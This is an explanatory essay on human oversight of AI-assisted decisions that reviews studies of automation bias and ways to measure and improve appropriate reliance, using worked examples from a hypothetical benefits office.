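Agencies and companies often answer worries about an automated system by promising that a person will review its decisions. Some of the best evidence for combining people and machines comes from a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common.

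Other studies have tested what happens when the machine is wrong. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

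In another study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. Like Skitka's students, they made errors of omission, but they were specialists working in their own field. Both studies were small and included far more machine errors than a hospital would normally see, so their figures don't apply directly to ordinary screening. The more frequent errors should, if anything, have made readers more suspicious of the AI.

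Training in AI does not reliably prevent people from being misled by a machine's bad advice. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them bad advice in three of six cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

A person using a machine can also do worse than the machine would alone. In a trial with 50 physicians and six written cases, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among physicians who could consult the language model GPT-4 and 74% among those who could not. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Six written cases are a narrow test, and a model's score on them doesn't show that it would be safe on a ward.

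Sánchez suggests that the contrast with breast screening arises because a spot marked by software on a scan is easier to check than a diagnosis written in fluent prose. A radiologist can quickly look at the spot, but a physician has to redo much of the reasoning to check the diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits with *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, which reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

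An easy check helps only if it uses evidence that does not come from the machine. The captain of the Royal Majesty could easily read the chart, but it had the same error as the display. Michigan's fraud investigators had a similar problem if they applied the same logic trees as the computer, which may partly explain why the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in their cases.

Some errors can be found only by comparing many decisions with the right answers. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismissed a false alert was right to do so, but could not tell from a single patient how bad the model was.

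A reviewer can be expected to catch errors when she has independent evidence, enough time to use it and the power to change the decision, and when she sees or hears about enough errors to know what to look for. Without these conditions, she may do little more than sign off on the machine's decisions. It also helps if she reaches her own view before she sees the machine's, because a wrong answer is then less likely to influence her.

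Even a conscientious reviewer may not have time to check every claim she signs. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can check 15 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If the office requires her to sign 50, she signs at least 35 without a proper check. A claimant can't tell whether his claim was properly checked, and may decide not to appeal because he believes a person has looked at it. Whatever the law requires of the reviewer, the office would learn more from 15 thorough checks of randomly chosen claims than from 50 signatures. Even if those daily checks caught every error, the office would need 200 working days without finding one to be 95% confident that the system errs in fewer than one claim in 1,000.

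## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

An office can test its reviewers with claims whose right answers it already knows. It shows them the machine's recommendations, records what they do, and calculates a score. The choice of score matters, because the same reviewer can look careful on one and careless on another.

### Why ratings and agreement rates fall short

A questionnaire is the easiest way to measure reliance, but people's answers only weakly predict what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it (the square of the correlation). People who made more use of the underlying evidence also reported relying on the system less, so a low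 rating may come from a reviewer who checks the evidence.

A person can follow advice often without following it when it is right, so a stronger correlation would not solve the problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies by Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis, found eight that reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight that reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither rate accounts for whether the AI was right.

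Suppose a clerk at the heating office decides 100 claims on her own, then sees a trained model's recommendation for each and makes a final decision. Her first decisions are right on 70 claims, and the model is right on 80. They differ on 40 claims, and she switches to the model's answer on 24 of them. Her final decisions agree with the model on 84 claims, but she had already reached the same answer on 60 of these, so the advice may have made no difference there.

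She switched on 24 of the 40 disputed claims, a switch rate of 60%. The model is right on 25 of those 40 claims and she is right on 15. With the same switch rate, she could end up right on as many as 94 of the 100 claims or as few as 64. She would be right on 94 if the model was right every time she switched, and on 64 if she switched on all 15 claims where it was wrong and only nine where it was right.

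### Three ways to sort the same decisions

Suppose the clerk switched to correct advice 17 times and to wrong advice seven times. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the literature, and her decisions would get a different label under each.

| Her first decision | Advice | Final decision | Claims | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
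| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 17 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
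| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Under this view, the clerk counts as relying appropriately on the advice for 55 claims that she had already got right. The appropriateness view, also used in ten studies, excludes these claims because they don't show whether she can tell good advice from bad. The dominance view, used in two, is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Its labels can confuse a reader who knows the other two views, since "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

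The usual rates under the traditional view are:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

The clerk followed 12 of 20 wrong recommendations and rejected eight of 80 correct ones, so her over-reliance rate is 60% and her under-reliance rate is 10%. Raees and Papangelis define these terms differently. They divide both counts by the number of cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed, and they count over-reliance only when the person started out right. The clerk initially disagreed with the model in 40 cases. In seven of them she started out right but followed a wrong recommendation, and in eight she rejected a correct one, so her over-reliance is 17.5% and her under-reliance is 20%. A manager who read the first pair of figures would warn her against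 trusting the model too much, while one who read the second might encourage her to trust it more.

The appropriateness view comes from Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023), whose two measures *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice correct

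relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

The clerk scores 17/25, or 68%, for relative AI reliance and 8/15, or 53%, for relative self-reliance. Measuring the two separately is useful because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

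Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used such a design at least once, but in some offices the recommendation is already on the screen when the clerk opens the file. A clerk who has already given an answer may also be less willing to change it.

### Telling good advice from bad, and readiness to follow it

A person who follows more advice will usually follow more of both the correct and the wrong advice. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how readily a person follows advice and how well they can tell correct advice from wrong advice.

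Let H be the share of correct advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice. Let z(x) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A person's sensitivity is zero if they follow correct and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive one means they lean towards rejecting it.

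In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this method to ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they rejected too much advice overall, given that the AI was right 77% of the time.

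The best criterion depends on how often the advice is right and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule. A reviewer weighs how much likelier the signs of trouble would be if the advice were wrong than if it were right, and overrides the advice only when this ratio exceeds:

β = (share of advice that is right / share that is wrong) × (cost of rejecting correct advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)

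If the advice is right 75% of the time and both mistakes are equally bad, β is 3. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting correct advice, β falls to 1. On this account, people over-rely when their criterion for accepting advice is too lenient for the stakes.

Sensitivity is hard to measure for one person because most tests contain few errors. Someone who catches all four errors in a test has F = 0, which makes z(F) infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

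### An experiment with used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings from a German website, each with an AI recommendation based on the photographs and technical details. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 12 of the 16.

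One group of 60 saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the separate verdicts the AI reached from the photographs alone and from the details alone. A third saw the recommendation with a written explanation, and the last saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

Across the four groups, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. This comparison understates how well they spotted errors, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. They overrode about 28% of the correct advice (20.8/75) and about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7/25), so they could tell the two apart, though not well.

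Mishra and colleagues define "appropriate reliance" as the share of decisions that were right. It was 61.8% in the group with the least information and 66.9% in the group with the most. Signal detection analysis gives a less favorable result.

| | Recommendation only | All verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
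| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.31 | −0.56 |

For the first group, F is 1 − 0.438, or 0.562, so d′ is z(0.678) − z(0.562), which is 0.46 − 0.16. A sensitivity of 0.31 means someone shown one correct and one wrong recommendation side by side would pick the correct one about 59% of the time, compared with about 61% at a sensitivity of 0.38. With only 240 judgements of wrong advice in each group, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

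The main change was in people's readiness to follow. If the criterion had moved from −0.31 to −0.56 while sensitivity stayed at 0.31, people would have been right about 66% of the time, so the shift in criterion accounts for roughly four of the five points gained.

Showing people the separate verdicts raised compliance when the verdicts agreed and made no difference when they conflicted. On listings where the verdicts agreed, showing them increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they differed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

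(People in this experiment decided once, with the advice in front of them, so nobody can work out their relative AI reliance or self-reliance. Their sensitivity also partly reflects how well they could judge car prices unaided, which makes it a poor match for the figures from Berger and colleagues.)

### What a rational decision-maker would have done

All these measures judge a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, but it can be sensible to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the person and the system are each to be right.

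They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. A person over-relies on the AI if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. The heating office's clerk has a reliance level of 60%.

Suppose that 20 of her 40 disputed claims are typed and 20 are handwritten, and that the model is right on 18 of the typed claims but only seven of the handwritten ones. An ideal clerk who knew this would follow the model on the typed claims and her own judgment on the rest, so the ideal reliance level is 50%. She would be right on 31 disputed claims and 86 claims in all. She would still follow wrong advice twice and reject correct advice seven times, so even an ideal clerk could not get a perfect score on Schemmer's two measures.

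| Decision-maker | Right decisions per 100 claims |
|---|---|
| Model alone (baseline) | 80 |
| Real clerk | 80 |
| Ideal clerk who must follow the model on 24 disputed claims | 84.8 |
| Ideal clerk (benchmark) | 86 |

The ideal clerk who must follow the model 24 times would do so on all the typed claims and four handwritten ones. Guo and colleagues use this figure to divide the real clerk's shortfall into two parts, each as a fraction of the six-claim gap between baseline and benchmark:

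reliance loss = (86 − 84.8) / 6 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (84.8 − 80) / 6 = 0.8

The clerk relies on the model too much, but this accounts for only a fifth of her shortfall. The rest comes from choosing the wrong claims to follow it on. Telling her that the model has trouble with handwriting could therefore help far more than telling her to trust it less.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed a well-known experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with advice from an AI of similar ability. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they encouraged over-reliance.

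The method can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding good teamwork. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to detect fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right 51% of the time. An ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so participants could hardly have beaten the AI however well they used its advice.

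The benchmark is harder to work out for real cases than for invented examples. If every case is different, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases, and an ideal decision-maker fitted to the results may benefit from information about the outcomes that people didn't have when they decided. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

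### Good reliance and a worse result

A person can reject most wrong advice, accept most correct advice, and still do worse than the AI alone. Let p be the AI's accuracy. The person is right when they follow correct advice or override wrong advice, so their accuracy is p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F). This exceeds p only if:

(1 − F) / (1 − H) > p / (1 − p)

To be right more often than an AI that is right 75% of the time, a reviewer has to override its wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they override its correct advice. In the used-car experiment the ratio was about 1.4, and every group did worse than the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be above 19. A reviewer who follows 90% of that AI's correct advice and overrides 80% of its wrong advice would look excellent on most measures, but would be right only 89.5% of the time.

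Someone with the sensitivity of the best-informed group, whose only goal was accuracy, should have overridden fewer than one in 100 of the AI's errors. They would have matched the AI's 75% accuracy by accepting almost everything. Researchers who score appropriate reliance by accuracy alone can therefore give the highest scores to people who approve the AI's output without scrutiny.

The result can change if the two mistakes aren't equally harmful. In every 100 decisions, the people who saw only the recommendation rejected 24.2 correct recommendations and accepted 14.1 wrong ones. Following the AI every time would have meant accepting all 25 wrong recommendations and rejecting no correct ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, these people do better than the AI, though they are right less often. Above about 3.6 times, they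 also do better than the group with all the verdicts and explanations, which accepted 16.1 wrong recommendations and rejected 17.0 correct ones. An office has to decide how harmful each mistake is before it can say which group relied on the AI more appropriately.

### What the experiments find on average

Teams of people and AI usually do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, teams did worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

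The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024 in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Teams of a person and an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI scored 73%, the team 69% and people alone 55%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, on average, teams showed losses in decision tasks and gains when creating content. Teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger.

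These averages don't predict what will happen in a particular office, because results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison with the better party uses only 54 of them, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. Comparing teams with whichever party scored higher also slightly biases the result against the teams, because luck partly determines which of two similar scores is higher. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the newer analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

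Teams do better if people don't have to judge the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. In all ten, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, compared with 34% for people who received its advice. They rejected only 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% for people who received advice, but disputes in which the AI was wrong were less common. The office would need a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

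### Is calibration the wrong target?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers put too much weight on calibration as a general goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. By any of the measures above, the hiker relied on the tool appropriately, because its advice was correct.

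The objection depends on a distinction from decision theory. In a small world, people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as success, even if they don't know the odds. In a large world, some of these are unknown or unknowable. Benk and Sokol hold that calibration makes sense only in small worlds, because it requires a right answer to score the advice against, a fixed standard and a settled question. An AI adviser may change what its user wants, which also changes the standard for judging its advice.

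They distinguish three levels of decision: which option to choose, what strategy to use for choosing, and what the goals and options are. Following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, which is one of several strategies. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or asked someone more experienced. An experiment that only lets people accept or reject a recommendation leaves out these possibilities and may turn a large-world problem into a small-world one that nobody faces.

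Defenders of calibration can reply that many automated decisions are close enough to small worlds. The law usually settles whether Ana is entitled to a heating allowance, and she is worse off if the clerk accepts a wrong refusal, even after thinking it through. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

A defender could also describe the hiker's mistake as poor calibration, since the tool deserved trust about distance but not about safety in a storm. Lee and See's idea of specificity already covers trust that varies by function. This description works for the hiker only because it is obvious afterwards which question mattered. Someone on the trail has to think of shelter before they can ask whether the tool accounts for it, and none of the reliance measures would capture whether they did.

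Benk and Sokol would rather judge decisions by the process, asking whether the person framed the problem around their own goals and chose a suitable strategy. They acknowledge that people may find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. In practice, researchers would still need evidence that a better process leads to better decisions, and in many cases that evidence would have to come from outcomes. Guo and colleagues' framework can include the cost of an injury if someone specifies it in advance, but it can't account for a consideration that everyone has overlooked.

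The objection therefore limits where reliance measures apply, but they are still useful within those limits. It also affects decisions that look well defined, because somebody has to choose the right answers used for scoring. Three experts set the used-car prices, and a different three might have disagreed about some of them. If researchers had tested Robodebt's staff using the scheme's own averages as the right answers, a caseworker who approved every debt would have scored perfectly. The heating office should have a lawyer work out the answers to its test claims from the law, without seeing the program's decisions.

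## What displays, explanations and checks do to reliance

If the heating office tests its clerk and finds that she follows too many wrong recommendations, it can change what she sees, for example by adding reasons, a confidence score or a warning, or by withholding the recommendation until she has made her own decision. Ideally, this would help her tell correct advice from wrong, but in experiments such changes have often just made people follow more of both or less of both.

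### Explanations that persuade

If the office's model refuses Ana and highlights the 100 from her sister, the clerk can see that it treated a loan as income. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two other common forms of explanation, a reason in ordinary language and a step-by-step account of the model's reasoning. Any of the three can be convincing without being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

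Many studies of explanations used an AI that was much more accurate than people. Participants could raise their scores by following it blindly, so a higher score was weak evidence that the explanations had helped them judge its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants decided whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions.

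Each group had about 100 people. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and a short written argument for law questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for those who saw the answer and confidence and 88% for those who also saw an explanation of the answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

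On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong and tended to make them more accurate when it was right, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. An explanation of this kind supports only one answer. If a review opens with praise and ends with complaints, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop reading before the complaints.

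Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by also highlighting the best evidence for the other answer on the half of the reviews where the AI was least confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, even when a researcher chose the highlights by hand. Explanations may have had little to add to the confidence score, since seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews were in the low-confidence half.

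### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain these disappointing results differently in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Following a written argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation saves the reader no effort and many people just accept the answer.

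Five studies with 731 people in total tested this with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could find the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance. Tracing a line is much less work than solving a maze of that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and people who had them over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. In a further test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

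Higher pay also reduced over-reliance in another study, in which 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Over-reliance was therefore partly a choice about how much effort to make, as the checking formula would predict. A display that cut the cost of a check from 20 to 2 would lower the error rate at which checking is worthwhile from 50% to 5% for the operator who bears only 50 of the loss from an error.

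The mazes were unusually well suited to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. But an explanation such as "Income exceeds the limit" reads the same whether the income figure is right or wrong. A list of the payments the model counted as income would help a clerk more, since she could spot a wrongly included "loan repayment" within seconds.

### Explanations with the evidence alongside

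*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026; the experiment forms a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*) tested written explanations on people who could also read the evidence. An AI judged eight claims true or false, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, 208 participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". They could open the two documents the AI had used without leaving the page.

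One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the documents supported or contradicted the claim. The rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
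| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Sensitivity, which measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong, works out at about 1.0 in all three groups. People opened less evidence when they had explanations, and apparently treated the explanations as summaries. Some used them to find faults, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Others found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

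Warren and colleagues plausibly credit the documents with helping people judge the AI well, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. It does suggest that convenience matters, since 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. The task also encouraged checking, because its whole purpose was to assess the AI, and participants who chose "do more research" didn't have to do any.

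Reading the evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. Similarly, a clerk may trust a bank statement because its figures are exact, even though it covers the wrong month.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on chatbots and other AI advisers, reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The review suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete.

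### Confidence scores and expressions of doubt

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct.

Suppose the heating office's model decides 100 claims, 60 with 95% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it is calibrated, it should get about 57 of the first 60 right and 24 of the other 40, or 81 in all. A clerk who gets 75% of claims right in both groups could follow the model on the 60 and decide the other 40 herself. She would then get about 57 + 30 = 87 right, compared with 81 for the model alone and 75 for her alone.

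Suppose the model is right just as often but reports 99% and 90% instead. A clerk who believed those scores would follow it on every claim and get only 81 right. Calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a model that reported 81% for every claim would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its scores couldn't help her decide which claims to check.

Neural networks often produce badly calibrated scores, as the model in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks did. Developers can correct this by comparing the scores with the right answers on a separate set of cases. If the model was right on 70% of the cases it scored at 90%, they change scores of 90% to 70%. The office would have to repeat the correction when the rules or the mix of claims changed.

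People respond to a certainty score even when it doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was lower. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that wrong verdicts were as common at high certainty as at low, which made the score useless for deciding which verdicts to use. The score also wasn't the probability that the verdict was right. The AI called the windmill claim false with 31% certainty, but if that verdict had only a 31% chance of being right, "true" would have been the better answer.

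A system can express doubt in words instead of numbers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a search tool gave wrong answers to medical questions and expressed its uncertainty either in the first person or impersonally. Warren and colleagues report that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues review, researchers matched the wording of a language model's explanations to its internal confidence, which brought users' confidence closer to the model's real accuracy. But a phrase of doubt is only as informative as the estimate behind it. If the office's model began every recommendation with "I'm not sure", the phrase wouldn't help the clerk decide which claims to check.

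### Systems that sometimes decline to answer

The office could also have its model withhold recommendations on the 40 claims with low confidence. Wrong recommendations would drop from 19 to three, so the clerk would have far fewer chances to over-rely, but she would also lose 24 correct ones. If she followed all the remaining advice and decided the other claims herself, she would again get about 87 right, without having to interpret any scores. However, the gaps might raise or lower her trust in the remaining advice.

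Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people respond differently to an AI's advice after it has declined to give any. In the study, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI abstained on two of the middle four decisions, displaying "No advice available". The other group got advice every time. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

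Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance of the later advice was higher with abstention (53.3%) than without it (38.2%). Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups, so it depended on how skilled people thought they were. The accuracy of their first answers did not predict it.

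Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than caused a rise. When self-rated experts had started with a bad option, those who always got advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on but only 41.4% later. Among those whose AI had abstained, acceptance went from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement, and that occasional abstentions give them a rest. Experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference must have another explanation.

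One possibility is that pointless advice irritated the experts. Where the AI abstained for one group, it told the other group to pick the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen well. The researchers looked for signs of irritation and found none, though with only 115 experts they could have missed a modest effect.

The experiment can't show what abstention does to over-reliance, because the AI's advice was always sound. The AI also abstained at random, although users had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. A real system would abstain when it was least sure, which should make its remaining advice more accurate. Users might then accept more of that advice, with good reason, but be less prepared for the three errors that remain.

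### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on a nutrition task. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, and in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the key ingredient.

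Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the suggestion, and could then revise it. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covers 199 people, who each used two of the designs. The researchers found no significant differences between the three forcing designs and mostly report them together.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of their choices under the ordinary designs and 48% with forcing. The share of correct choices on those questions rose from 8% to 27%, but people who had no AI got 49% right. For the whole decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

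Overall accuracy hardly changed, with people identifying the key ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages imply about 67% accuracy in those cases with forcing and 72% without. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise describe forcing as reducing reliance on both correct and wrong suggestions. Forcing may still suit an office where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

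Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though these differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an office that chose its software by staff satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

The forcing designs mostly helped people who scored high on a short questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking. In this group, the share of the time people followed wrong ingredient suggestions fell from 77% without forcing to 57% with it. For other people it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. People who enjoyed hard thinking also liked the forcing designs less than others did.

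Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long each design took, but a 30-second wait on each claim would add 25 minutes to the day of a clerk who handles 50. Having her decide every claim before seeing the recommendation would take much longer, and would use up most of the time the office had hoped to save. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the few cases where a model predicts that it will improve the decision. For instance, the office could hide the recommendation on low-confidence claims until the clerk has decided.

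### Warnings, warmth and an organisation's name

A warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is the easiest of these measures to add, but Blanchard and colleagues find the evidence for it weak and mixed. In one experiment they review, medical students who saw that warning followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice about as often as students who did not. In another, advice about checking sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. A clerk who already knows that the model is sometimes wrong cannot use such a warning to judge whether a particular claim is correct.

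Warnings about where a system fails look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes an older experiment with self-driving cars, in which people who learned what their car could and could not do had fewer accidents with the less capable car. The heating office could tell its clerk that the model often misreads handwriting, but somebody would have to discover that first and update the warning after each repair.

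Chatbots also tend to be friendly. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. For some participants the chatbot used emojis and began with "Amazing question!", while for others it gave the same answers in a neutral tone. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

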